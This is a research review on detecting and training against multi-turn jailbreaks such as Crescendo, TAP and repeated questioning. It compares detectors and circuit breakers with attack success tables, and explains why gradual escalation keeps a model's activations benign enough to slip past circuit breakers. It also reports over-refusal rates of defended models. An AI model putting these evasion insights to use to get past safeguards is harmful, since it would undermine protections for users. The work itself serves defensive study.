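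The target's replies are more promising, because their path stays still while the target refuses and jumps when it complies. But a jump caused by the harmful answer itself comes too late for an early warning. PsychoPass could give one only if the refusals changed beforehand, perhaps by becoming longer or less firm. If the attacker rewords the question each time, the user's path also moves, though probably less than in Crescendo.

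A TAP request has no path until the target replies. After that, path length, displacement and average step size all equal the distance between the prompt and the reply. Most features that track change over time have no meaningful value for two points. The logistic regression version of PsychoPass replaces any missing feature with the median from its training data, so a TAP request's score would be based partly on what is typical of Crescendo.

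### Adding up risk over turns

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, also use a conversation's history, but their defence relies on language models that read the content. It needs no training examples, only written instructions for the models. It works as follows:

1. One module scores the current request from 1 to 5. Call this score $R$.
2. A second module reads the conversation so far and labels it safe or unsafe.
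3. A third judges whether the target's reply might help someone cause harm. It runs only in certain cases, such as when the request has a medium score, and its verdict counts towards the next turn.
4. The decision module combines these judgments into a risk score.

The risk score for a turn is

$$F = R + \left(1 - \frac{R-1}{4}\right) H, \qquad H = \sqrt{\alpha J_h^2 + \beta J_r^2}.$$

Here $J_h$ comes from the previous verdict on the conversation and $J_r$ from the previous verdict on a reply. Each is zero if the verdict was safe and a fixed positive number otherwise. Their weights are $\alpha$ and $\beta$. THRD also adds a penalty if the score has not fallen over three consecutive turns. It answers normally up to a score of 2, answers with safety constraints up to 3.5, and refuses above that. After one refusal, it refuses every later request in the conversation.

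If $H = 2$, a request scored 3 has a total risk of $3 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4$, and THRD refuses it. Without the suspicious history, the same request would get a constrained answer. History matters less as the current request becomes more dangerous, and not at all when $R = 5$.

Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small open models against X-Teaming and Tempest. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench and AdvBench, two standard collections of harmful requests.

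| Target and attack | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, THRD | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, THRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, X-Teaming | 100% | 4.0% | 98.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Tempest | 84.3% | 2.1% | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, X-Teaming | 86.7% | 1.6% | 92.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, Tempest | 84.7% | 0.6% | 73.0% | 1.0% |

The reductions are large, but not all of them seem to require the conversation's history. Two existing defences, PROACT and SAGE, handled each turn separately and cut Tempest's success rate to between 2.4% and 6.7%. With the same defences, X-Teaming's success rate was 17.5% to 86.2%. The evidence for following a conversation over time therefore comes mainly from X-Teaming.

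Ma and colleagues also report when THRD first refused an X-Teaming attack. On Qwen, it refused 18.0% at turn 1, 55.8% at turn 2 and 26.2% later. On Llama, the shares were 29.1%, 61.8% and 9.1%. Because THRD caught over 70% of attacks only at turn 2 or later, they conclude that a defence must combine information across turns. This does not quite follow, since the second message may have been more explicit than the first. If so, a filter that read only the second message could have caught it too.

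A better test is to remove parts of THRD. On Llama, X-Teaming succeeded on 86.7% of HarmBench requests without a defence and on 33.3% when THRD used only the score for the current request. Adding the conversation and reply modules lowered the rate to 1.6%. Judging each message separately thus stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but using the earlier turns stopped most of the rest.

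The order of those earlier turns may matter less than their content. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the history, Tempest's success rate rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. They take this to confirm that order matters, but the changes are tiny. Tempest was also a poor choice for this test, because defences that ignore history nearly stop it. Shuffling X-Teaming conversations would be more informative.

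On XSTest, the collection of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, refusals rose only slightly, from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama. But XSTest consists of single questions, and false alarms matter more in long conversations because THRD's refusals are permanent. If 1% of harmless turns triggered one independently, 18% of 20-turn conversations would end in refusal. THRD also added about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 on Llama with one consumer graphics card, which would be too slow for most chat services.

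Ma and colleagues did not test Crescendo, TAP or repeated questions. THRD's design suggests it would stop an attacker who keeps asking a refused question in the same conversation, because the first refusal would also apply to the repeats. But opening a new conversation clears the history, so against resampling or TAP, THRD could use only its score for the current request. THRD stopped every attack by AutoDAN, a program that writes single-message jailbreaks, but so did PROACT and SAGE.

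### Patterns in what an agent does

Agents are language models that can use tools such as email and files, so a detector can analyse their actions as well as messages. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, borrow methods that banks use to spot suspicious series of payments. Their detector scores a session before each action, using 42 features such as how often the agent has recently used risky tools and whether it is emailing a new recipient.

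They tested it on four patterns of attack. In the first, the agent reads a sensitive file and then emails the contents to an outsider. In the second, harmless web requests come before the theft. The third moves step by step towards more dangerous tools, and the fourth reads several sensitive files in a row before sending anything. None of these is Crescendo, TAP or a repeated question, and they aim to make the agent take a harmful action rather than write a forbidden answer.

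The test set contained 1,200 attacks and 1,200 harmless sessions, and the detector scored each session at several points.

| Detector | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter, current turn | 0.63 | 100% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Language model embedding, current turn | 0.85 | 100% | 15% | 0.26 |
| Language model embedding, last three turns | 0.94 | 99% | 55% | 0.71 |
| Fraud-style detector, whole session | 0.97 | 90% | 66% | 0.76 |

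Yu and colleagues emphasise that single-turn detectors based on language model embeddings had an F1 of at most 0.26. The two such detectors they list are the same method under different names, and the simple keyword filter did better. The low F1 also understates how well attacks can be detected from a single turn. The embedding detector had an AUROC of 0.85, so it usually ranked attacks above harmless sessions. It caught only 15% of attacks, with almost no false alarms, because its alarm threshold was very strict. A lower threshold would have caught more.

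Using several turns still has a clear advantage in this data, but the way Yu and colleagues built the data contributes to it. They generated every session from templates and deliberately spread the signs of attack across turns. They also define an attack partly as a sensitive file read combined with an external transfer. One of the detector's features is the number of turns between those two events, so by the end of such a session the detector is close to checking whether the session meets the definition.

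The harmless sessions also came from templates, and real users are less predictable. Sheta and colleagues found that their gradient-based jailbreak detector had an AUROC of 0.98 against synthetic harmless conversations but only 0.76 against real ones. A threshold they set on the synthetic conversations wrongly flagged more than 90% of the real ones.

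## Whether a detector fitted to one attack recognises another

Researchers can measure directly whether detectors transfer by training one on each attack strategy and testing every detector on every strategy. Existing studies have tested only a few of these combinations, mostly for strategies other than Crescendo, TAP and repeated questions.

### The transfer table

The AUROCs in this example are invented. They show what three possible patterns would look like.

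| Invented pattern | Trained on | Tested on Crescendo | Tested on TAP | Tested on repeated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common signature | Crescendo | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| | TAP | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| | Repeated questions | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Separate signatures | Crescendo | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| | TAP | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| | Repeated questions | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| One-way transfer | Crescendo | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
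| | TAP | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| | Repeated questions | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Every detector does well on new examples of the attack strategy it was fitted to. The first two patterns match what the two views on signatures predict. This includes the result that a Crescendo detector falls below chance on repeated questions, because it relies on change between messages.

In the one-way pattern, the detector fitted to Crescendo recognises the other two attacks, but the detectors fitted to those attacks don't recognise Crescendo. This could happen if the Crescendo detector detects a dangerous subject even when the user approaches it indirectly, while the other two detect only an open request.

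A low score on a new strategy can mean that the detector failed to transfer or that the new strategy is hard for any detector of that kind. Comparing it with a detector trained on the new strategy separates the two. If $A_{i \to j}$ is the AUROC of a detector trained on strategy $i$ and tested on strategy $j$, the loss from transfer is

$$L_{i \to j} = A_{j \to j} - A_{i \to j}.$$

In the example with separate signatures, the detector fitted to TAP scores 0.93 on TAP and the one fitted to Crescendo scores 0.52, so the loss from Crescendo to TAP is $0.93 - 0.52 = 0.41$. If the TAP detector had scored only 0.55 on TAP, the loss would be 0.03, and the problem would be the type of detector.

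The comparison is fair only if the strategy is the only thing that changes, so several other things have to stay the same:

- Length: each set of attacks needs harmless conversations with the same number of turns. Length alone explains most of PsychoPass's near-perfect first result.
- Harmless traffic: the harmless conversations should come from the same source for every strategy, preferably from real users.
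- Harmful requests: every strategy should pursue the same goals, and some of the harmless conversations should cover the same subjects.
- Attacker model: otherwise the detector may learn one model's writing style.
- Target model: its replies and activations affect many detectors' scores.
- Judge: it decides which attacks count as successful, so a change of judge changes the test set.

Researchers also have to keep whole strategies out of the training data. The benchmark in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* mixes seven categories of attack. Its leakage rules remove test conversations that have the same opening, ending or full text as a training conversation. They would still allow a Crescendo conversation in the training set and another, on a different subject, in the test set, so a good overall score is little evidence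 of how the detector would handle an eighth category.

### A gradient detector on two kinds of conversation

The most detailed evidence on Crescendo comes from Sheta and colleagues, who tested one detector on two families of multi-turn attack. They started from GradSafe, an existing method for single prompts. GradSafe pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes a gradient, which describes how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the probability of that reply. Harmful prompts, unlike harmless ones, tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction.

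GradSafe stores the average gradient of a few unsafe prompts as a reference, $u$. The score of a new input $x$ with gradient $g(x)$ is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$S(x) = \frac{g(x) \cdot u}{\lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}.$$

The calculation uses only the parameters that best separate harmful from harmless prompts, and the model doesn't have to write a reply first.

Sheta and colleagues added a sliding window so that GradSafe could be applied to conversations. The detector discards the target's replies and scores up to $W$ consecutive user turns at a time. In a conversation with four user turns and $W = 3$, it scores turn 1, turns 1 and 2, turns 1 to 3, and turns 2 to 4. The conversation's score is the highest of these.

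The first attack set contained 537 conversations written by people. For the second, a 70-billion-parameter attacker model ran Crescendo on 200 harmful requests and succeeded on 149. The harmless set was 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. The table's first two result columns give AUROCs on Llama 3.1 8B, and the last gives them on Qwen2.5 7B, with a new reference built for that model.

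| User turns scored together | Human-written attacks | Successful Crescendo attacks | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, the detector separated the human-written attacks from ordinary conversations fairly well but did no better than chance on Crescendo. With longer windows, it usually ranked successful Crescendo attacks as safer than harmless conversations. On Qwen2.5, it barely worked even for the human-written attacks.

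More context also made the detector worse on Llama. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which harmless turns in the same window pull the gradient away from the unsafe reference. The pattern held in conversations with seven or more user turns, where the detector reached 0.86 with single-turn windows and 0.74 with the whole history. Dilution can't be a general rule, however, because scoring the whole history worked best on Qwen2.5.

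Part of Crescendo's low score may come from length. Sheta and colleagues matched the harmless conversations to the length of the human-written attacks. As a result, 63% of the harmless conversations had at least four user turns, while at least half of the Crescendo attacks had three or fewer. The detector keeps the highest score it finds, so a longer conversation has more chances to produce a high one. If all turns had independent scores from the same distribution, an attack with $a$ turns would score above a harmless conversation with $b$ turns with probability

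$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

For three turns against six, that is 0.33, close to the AUROCs in the table, even though the detector could not tell the turns apart. Real scores within a conversation are unlikely to be independent, which would make the effect smaller. Length also can't easily explain the whole-history result, because each conversation has only one score there and the AUROC is still 0.32. A test with harmless conversations as long as the Crescendo attacks would show how much of the failure remains once length is matched.

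The experiment shows only that one fixed detector works on one family of attacks and fails on another. It doesn't test transfer between the two, because the detector's reference came from single unsafe prompts rather than from either set of conversations. In a pilot, the researchers built the reference from multi-turn attacks instead, and the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75. The pilot used 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, too few to settle whether training on conversations would help.

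The 51 Crescendo attempts missing from the main result provide some indirect evidence about repeated questions. These attempts crashed because the attacker's prompt was too long, and Sheta and colleagues replaced each one with the original harmful request as a single message. Including them raised the single-turn AUROC from 0.5018 to 0.5856. Since AUROC is an average over attacks, the value $x$ for the 51 open requests follows from

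$$200 \times 0.5856 = 149 \times 0.5018 + 51x,$$

which gives $x \approx 0.83$. An attacker who resamples sends this kind of request in every new conversation. Repeating it word for word in one conversation would leave the highest single-turn score unchanged. This detector would therefore probably rank repeated questions much better than Crescendo, although nobody in the study tested them as a strategy.

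### What an alarm is worth

The detector's threshold transferred even less well than its ranking. Sheta and colleagues set the threshold using 183 harmless conversations they had generated with Gemini 2.5 Pro, on subjects such as cooking and travel. It wrongly flagged only 8.74% of these with three-turn windows, but more than 90% of the real conversations. The generated conversations were polished and mostly two turns long, while the real ones were longer and included role-play and sensitive subjects.

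Setting the threshold on real conversations avoids this failure, but false alarms remain a problem. In its best setting, with single-turn windows, the detector caught 50.8% of the human-written attacks at a false positive rate of 10%. If a share $\pi$ of all conversations are attacks, and the detector has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

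In the experiment, 21% of the conversations were attacks, so 58% of the alarms would be correct. Attacks are much rarer on a real service, so a smaller share of the alarms would be correct there.

| Share of conversations that are attacks | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 36.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |

The detector could still help choose conversations for a second, more accurate check, but blocking every flagged conversation would affect a tenth of ordinary users.

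These figures apply only to the human-written attacks. If the detector flagged 10% of Crescendo attacks and 10% of harmless conversations, an alarm would not help tell the two apart.

### Transfer between conversational attacks on private data

The published experiment closest to a true transfer test concerns privacy. In *NEUROFILTER*, Das and Fioretto (2026) studied agents that hold sensitive information and may share some of it with some people. In one scenario, an assistant may tell an insurance agent about a patient's latest hospital visit but not about the rest of the patient's medical history. An attack is an attempt to obtain information that the recipient shouldn't receive.

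Their detector, NeuroFilter, reads the model's activations after each user message. Let $a_t$ be the activation after the first $t$ messages. Activation velocity is the change caused by the latest message:

$$v_t = a_t - a_{t-1}.$$

A linear probe learns a direction $w$ that separates the velocities in attacks from those in harmless conversations. NeuroFilter then adds up how far the conversation has moved in this direction and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold:

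$$C_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} v_k \cdot w = (a_t - a_0) \cdot w.$$

The second expression follows because the intermediate activations cancel. If three messages move the conversation by +2, −1 and +3 along $w$, the total is 4, the same as for one message that moves it by +4. Training uses individual steps, but the final score depends only on where the conversation started and where it is now. NeuroFilter therefore can't distinguish gradual escalation from a sudden jump to the same point.

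The training attacks came from CMPL, a benchmark in which an attacker model plans a long conversation to extract private information. Das and Fioretto used 80 conversations of 20 turns each, half for training and half for testing. They then ran three attacks they had not trained on, Crescendo, GOAT and TAP, against the protected agents.

With a threshold chosen on CMPL conversations, NeuroFilter detected every CMPL test attack within three turns. It flagged Crescendo and GOAT somewhat less often at each turn and took longer to detect them, up to seven turns on gpt-oss-20b. With a threshold of zero, where any net movement towards a privacy violation raises an alarm, it detected all Crescendo and GOAT attacks within five turns. The direction NeuroFilter learned from CMPL therefore transferred well, and much of the delay came from the threshold.

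Detecting an attack at turn seven helps only if the agent hasn't already disclosed the information, and Das and Fioretto do not compare the time of detection with the time of disclosure for these attacks. They also give conflicting accounts of false alarms at the first threshold, reporting none in one place and a harmless conversation flagged for six turns in another. The test set had at most 40 harmless conversations, so even if the detector flagged none of them, its underlying false positive rate could still be about 7%.

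Crescendo, GOAT and TAP also sought the same private details as the training attacks, and GPT-4o mini wrote all the attacks. This keeps the attacker model and the goal constant, as a transfer test should, but the detector could then succeed by recognising attempts to obtain those details, whatever the strategy.

Other results in the study support this explanation. The directions learned for the insurance and scheduling privacy scenarios were almost at right angles, so a detector for one would probably be of little use for the other. A probe trained on general jailbreaks never exceeded 65% accuracy on single-message privacy attacks in the insurance scenario, but a detector built from separate probes for the forbidden details, such as particular parts of the patient's record, was more than 93.5% accurate in most later layers. NeuroFilter seems to transfer much better between strategies than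 between goals.

A detector for attacks on system prompts, the hidden instructions that developers give a model, shows similar behaviour. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested the detector on four attack families, leaving each out of training in turn. The detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the omitted family and flagged no harmless prompts. All four families were designed to extract the system prompt, so the detector may again have learned to recognise the goal. General jailbreak detection is harder because the forbidden subjects vary widely.

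NeuroFilter's results on TAP would be especially useful here, but Das and Fioretto show them only in a chart and discuss only Crescendo and GOAT in detail. They used the version of TAP in PyRIT, with a depth of 5, a width of 3 and a branching factor of 2. Those settings allow at most 24 queries under the published algorithm. It would also matter whether their setup kept earlier exchanges in the target's conversation.

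### Evidence from single prompts

TAP's finished prompts are single messages, so studies of single-prompt detectors are directly relevant. The discouraging 2024 result from Kirch and colleagues came from probes that predict which attacks will succeed. Recognising an attack, whether or not it succeeds, is a different task, and some recent detectors do it fairly well for TAP.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that read model internals on twelve attack families, including PAIR and TAP. One of them, MTK, compares a new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer of the model, it sorts the references by their distance from the new prompt and finds the $k$ nearest harmless ones. If $m_j$ harmful references come before the $j$-th of these, MTK records

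$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j.$$

The value $r$ is the average rank of the $k$ nearest harmless references. Suppose $k = 2$ and the five closest references are, in order, harmful, harmless, harmful, harmful and harmless. The harmless ones rank second and fifth, so $r = 3.5$. MTK then checks whether the sequence of $r$ values across layers is unusual for a harmless prompt.

MTK's harmful references were ordinary harmful prompts, with no examples of TAP. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on real user prompts, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. The table shows how many attacks MTK caught on four models. The SAA attack puts the request into a template and adds an optimised suffix.

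| Target model | TAP | PAIR | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 80.0% | 76.8% | 11.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0% | 82.8% | 0.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.0% | 90.6% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 82.0% | 72.6% | 2.6% |

The TAP figures come from only 50 prompts, but they are consistent across models. TAP's off-topic check probably helps the detector, because every prompt that passes it still contains a harmful request. Crescendo's early messages contain no such request, which may be why the gradient detector failed on that attack.

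The SAA column shows that AUROC can be misleading. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but caught almost none of the attacks. If every attack scores higher than exactly 92% of harmless prompts, the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that only 5% of harmless prompts exceed misses every attack. A transfer table should therefore include detection rates at a fixed false positive rate as well as AUROCs.

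At a stricter false positive rate of 1%, the best of the four internal detectors caught only 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families, although its average AUROC was 0.938.

A natural response to a missed attack is to add examples of it to the detector's references. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by replacing 200 of MTK's harmful references with prompts built like SAA. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They reset the threshold after each replacement.

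| Target model | SAA caught, control | SAA caught, SAA examples added | Other families caught, control | Other families caught, SAA examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On three of the four models, the examples made the detector far better at catching SAA, though on two of these, Llama 3 and Vicuna, it caught slightly fewer of the other attacks. On Mistral, it got no better at catching SAA and lost most of its ability to catch the other attacks. Adding Crescendo examples to a detector could have similar side effects, so anyone who does this should retest it on the attacks it already caught. The size of the effect may be specific to MTK, which depends on the order of its references.

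Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, also found that a detector's success depended on the attack. They trained a probe on the middle layer of each target model. On Vicuna, the probe blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts but only 22% of those with a fixed adversarial suffix. On Llama 2, it blocked 94% of the plain prompts and 93% of those with the suffix. The same kind of detector can therefore transfer to a new attack on one model but not on another, which is a reason to fill in the transfer table for more than one target.

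Their comparison of two automated attacks is particularly relevant to TAP. One was a genetic search that combined prewritten sentences, and the other was an attacker model that read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts, much as PAIR does. Both could check their drafts against a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe.

| Attack on Vicuna | Success rate without a guard | Success rate with the guard |
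|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 74% | 3% |
| Attacker model | 22% | 19% |

The guard stopped nearly all of the genetic attacks but made little difference to those written by the attacker model. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the attacker model's attempts failed against the guard, but 78% failed without it. The attacker model had a median budget of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. The smaller budget can explain its lower success against the unprotected model, but not why it got past the guard more often than the genetic search did. The defended searches generally started from prompts that had already worked on the unprotected model, so the comparison may understate the guard's effect.

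These results seem less encouraging for TAP than MTK's do. The detectors and models differ, and so do the conditions, since Tehabsim and colleagues used a fixed collection of prompts written by attackers without access to the detector. An attacker who can test drafts against a detector will usually evade it more often than a fixed collection of attacks does.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) also tested probes on attack templates left out of training. But Mitra wrote in a note added in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, so they can't count as evidence for or against transfer.

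### The test that is still missing

A brief search found no detector trained on Crescendo and tested on TAP. The studies above come close. Sheta and colleagues tested a detector on Crescendo but did not train it on that attack. Das and Fioretto trained on one conversational attack and tested on others, but only for attempts to obtain private data. Tehabsim and colleagues tested TAP against detectors trained on ordinary harmful prompts. None of these studies tested repeated-question attacks.

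The missing experiment would need little new attack software. Ozmen and Majumdar ran Crescendo with PyRIT, which also includes TAP, and a repeated-question attack needs only a loop that resends the same message. More work would go into choosing the harmless conversations and keeping the conditions equal.

The test would also need to be fairly large. If a detector caught half of the TAP attacks, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points with 50 attacks and about 5 with 400. Measuring a false positive rate of 1% to within half a point takes about 1,500 harmless conversations of each length tested. For TAP, the researchers should count both the prompts that the detector catches and the harmful requests for which it catches every successful prompt, because an attacker needs only one prompt to get through.

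## Whether safety training against one attack protects against others

Developers can also defend against jailbreaks by training the model itself not to produce harmful answers. They can train only on attacks they already know, so transfer to new attacks matters as much here as it does for detectors.

### Refusal training and circuit breakers

Refusal training trains a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest version, the model learns to reproduce the refusal. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the data also include a harmful answer to each request, and the model learns to prefer the refusal.

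Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, change the model's activations instead of teaching it a reply. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and gives both versions the same harmful request and answer. If $h_0$ is the original model's activation vector and $h$ is the new model's, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h \cdot h_0}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert h_0 \rVert}\right).$$

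The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Suppose $h_0$ is (3, 4). Before training, $h$ equals $h_0$, so the cosine is 1. If training moves $h$ to (4, −3), the vectors are at right angles and the loss is zero. A second loss keeps the activations for harmless conversations close to the originals. When the trained model starts on a harmful answer, it can no longer continue in the usual way and often produces gibberish.

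In principle, the training should work against any attack, because it depends on the answer and not on how the attacker obtained it. In practice, developers first tested both methods on single prompts. Refusal training mostly used short, single-turn conversations, and the standard benchmarks ran automated attacks that sent one message. Human testing was the main alternative, but Li, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that it costs orders of magnitude more. Even the code for Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, was not yet public when they ran their tests.

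### Human attackers against four defences

Li, Han and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, tested four defended versions of Llama 3 8B by having experienced human attackers try 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each attacker had up to 30 minutes per request in a chat interface, and up to three people could try the same request. A jailbreak counted as a success only if a human reviewer accepted it and GPT-4o then confirmed it. GPT-4o rejected about 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that the reviewers had accepted, so the human success rates are conservative.

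For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-turn attacks and counted a request as jailbroken if any of them worked. The four defences were circuit breakers; latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during training; DERTA, which teaches a model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer; and Cygnet, a closed model from Gray Swan that also uses circuit breakers. Cygnet's results on automated attacks come from its developers' own paper.

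| Defence | Human attackers | Any of six automated attacks | PAIR alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 29.6% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

According to Scale AI's summary of the study, people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had reported single-digit attack success rates. This is accurate for Cygnet and nearly accurate for latent adversarial training. But people succeeded only 51.7% of the time against circuit breakers, and DERTA was already weak against the automated attacks.

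The human and automated attacks also differed in several ways. The people could use many turns, adjust the model's randomness and send unlimited messages within the time limit. The programs sent single prompts but, in two cases, had access to the model's weights. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, which suggests that conversation helped. But nobody asked the same people to try with one message, so the study can't separate the effect of extra turns from that of human skill. Li, Han and colleagues caution against treating the figures as a one-to-one comparison.

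They released 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 messages. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since all four defences were applied to a small model from 2024. Conley and Chang found that newer models differ widely in how well they resist multi-turn attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 with automated attacks, which probably understate what a patient person could achieve.

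### Why Crescendo may not trip a circuit breaker

In July 2025, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft proposed an explanation for this failure in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They compared Llama 3 8B with a version that had circuit breakers, running Crescendo 20 times for each of ten harmful requests, with up to ten turns and ten backtracks. Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of runs on the original model and 54.2% on the protected one. Zou and colleagues had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks that were not in the training data.

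The benefit of circuit breakers depended heavily on the request. The attack success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for instructions on making a petrol bomb, but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for instructions on converting a firearm to automatic fire. Each rate comes from 20 runs or fewer, so the rise may be due to chance.

To find out how the models represented the attacks, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a probe to classify each token (a word or part of a word) in a reply as harmful or benign, using activations from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn examples. The probe was more than 99% accurate on held-out tokens. They then took five successful Crescendo conversations, written by hand, kept the final harmful answer fixed, and varied only how many of the earlier turns the model could see.

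The probe classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful when more of the conversation was included. In four of the five cases, adding just one earlier turn sharply reduced the share. When the researchers replaced the whole conversation with a direct request, the share rose substantially, although the answer was identical. They suggest that each Crescendo message lacks explicitly harmful context, so the model's activations stay in a benign region even while it writes the forbidden answer. A circuit breaker trained on harmful activations would then not trigger.

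*SafeDialBench* (2025), which tests models in multi-turn dialogues, offers some indirect support. It reports that safety scores stay stable for three or four turns and then fall sharply, and it attributes the fall to the build-up of context. But an attacker usually saves the most harmful request for last, so scores would probably fall late in the conversation even if the build-up of context had no effect.

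The Microsoft experiment also leaves cause and effect unclear. All five conversations had already bypassed the circuit breakers, so they were likely to have benign-looking activations. Failed Crescendo attempts would make a useful comparison, because if their activations looked equally benign, something else must have stopped them. The probe was also trained only on single-turn examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that it may have been detecting some difference other than harmfulness. Placing a few unrelated, harmless turns before a direct request would show whether a longer conversation is enough to produce the effect.

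### Whether this explains TAP and repeated questions

The explanation fits TAP poorly, because each TAP prompt is a request for the harmful information in a new conversation, with no innocent turns before it. A story inside the prompt could have a similar effect, and Ball and colleagues found that successful single-prompt jailbreaks weaken the model's representation of harm. Still, if circuit breakers fail because harmful context is missing, they should hold up better against TAP than against Crescendo.

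Limited evidence suggests that training on plain harmful requests transfers fairly well to disguised versions of the same request. PAIR, the simpler attack on which TAP builds, succeeded against circuit breakers for only 5.4% of requests, and Li, Han and colleagues note that Cygnet's developers reported no successes for a variant of TAP called TAP-T. This evidence does not include a test of the full TAP algorithm, with its usual budget, on the protected model that Crescendo defeated.

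Repeating a question doesn't build up benign context either. In a new conversation, the model starts from the same activations every time, and only the random choice of words can change the outcome. In a single conversation, the context fills with refusals or gibberish. Attackers in the Scale AI study found that one gibberish reply from the model with circuit breakers spoiled the rest of the conversation, so they had to go back or start again. Repeating a question within one conversation should therefore work badly against circuit breakers, while the success of repeating it in new conversations would depend on how often the model happens to produce a harmful answer.

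Other defences may be less resistant to persistence. Cygnet's website ends a conversation when its circuit breaker trips, but its API did not. Attackers who continued past that point succeeded with 17 of the 71 requests they had otherwise failed to jailbreak. They could change tactics, so this measures persistence in general rather than exact repetition. One attacker also implied that DERTA complied with repeated requests, but this was an informal impression, and the attacker may not have tried the same approach on other models.

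### Training on conversations

If the problem is that the training data contain only single prompts, the obvious remedy is to add conversations. Ren, Li and colleagues did this in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024), using their own attack, ActorAttack (later renamed ActorBreaker). The attack starts with people, books or organisations related to a harmful subject and moves closer to that subject over several turns. The researchers built 1,680 training dialogues from 600 harmful requests. A judge found where the target model's replies first became harmful, and the researchers inserted a refusal there.

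On Llama 3 8B, ActorAttack's success rate was 78.0% without a defence and 32.0% after supervised fine-tuning on dialogues from the attack. Circuit breakers trained only on single prompts reduced the rate to 28.0%, and adding the dialogues to their training reduced it to 16.5%. Most of the improvement from circuit breakers therefore came without any multi-turn data. These results don't show how well the model resists other attacks.

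Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the more important test in *X-Boundary*. They trained models on the same dialogues, then tried Crescendo and RedQueen, two attacks that were not in the training data. RedQueen presents a harmful request as an attempt to prevent harm. They also measured how often the models refused harmless requests, using four collections of questions that resemble dangerous ones. The last column of the table averages the four refusal rates for Llama 3 8B.

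| Training | ActorAttack (seen) | RedQueen (unseen) | Crescendo (unseen) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 25.0% | 34.0% | 9.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 37.2% |
| DPO | 17.5% | 5.0% | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 34.8% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 14.8% |

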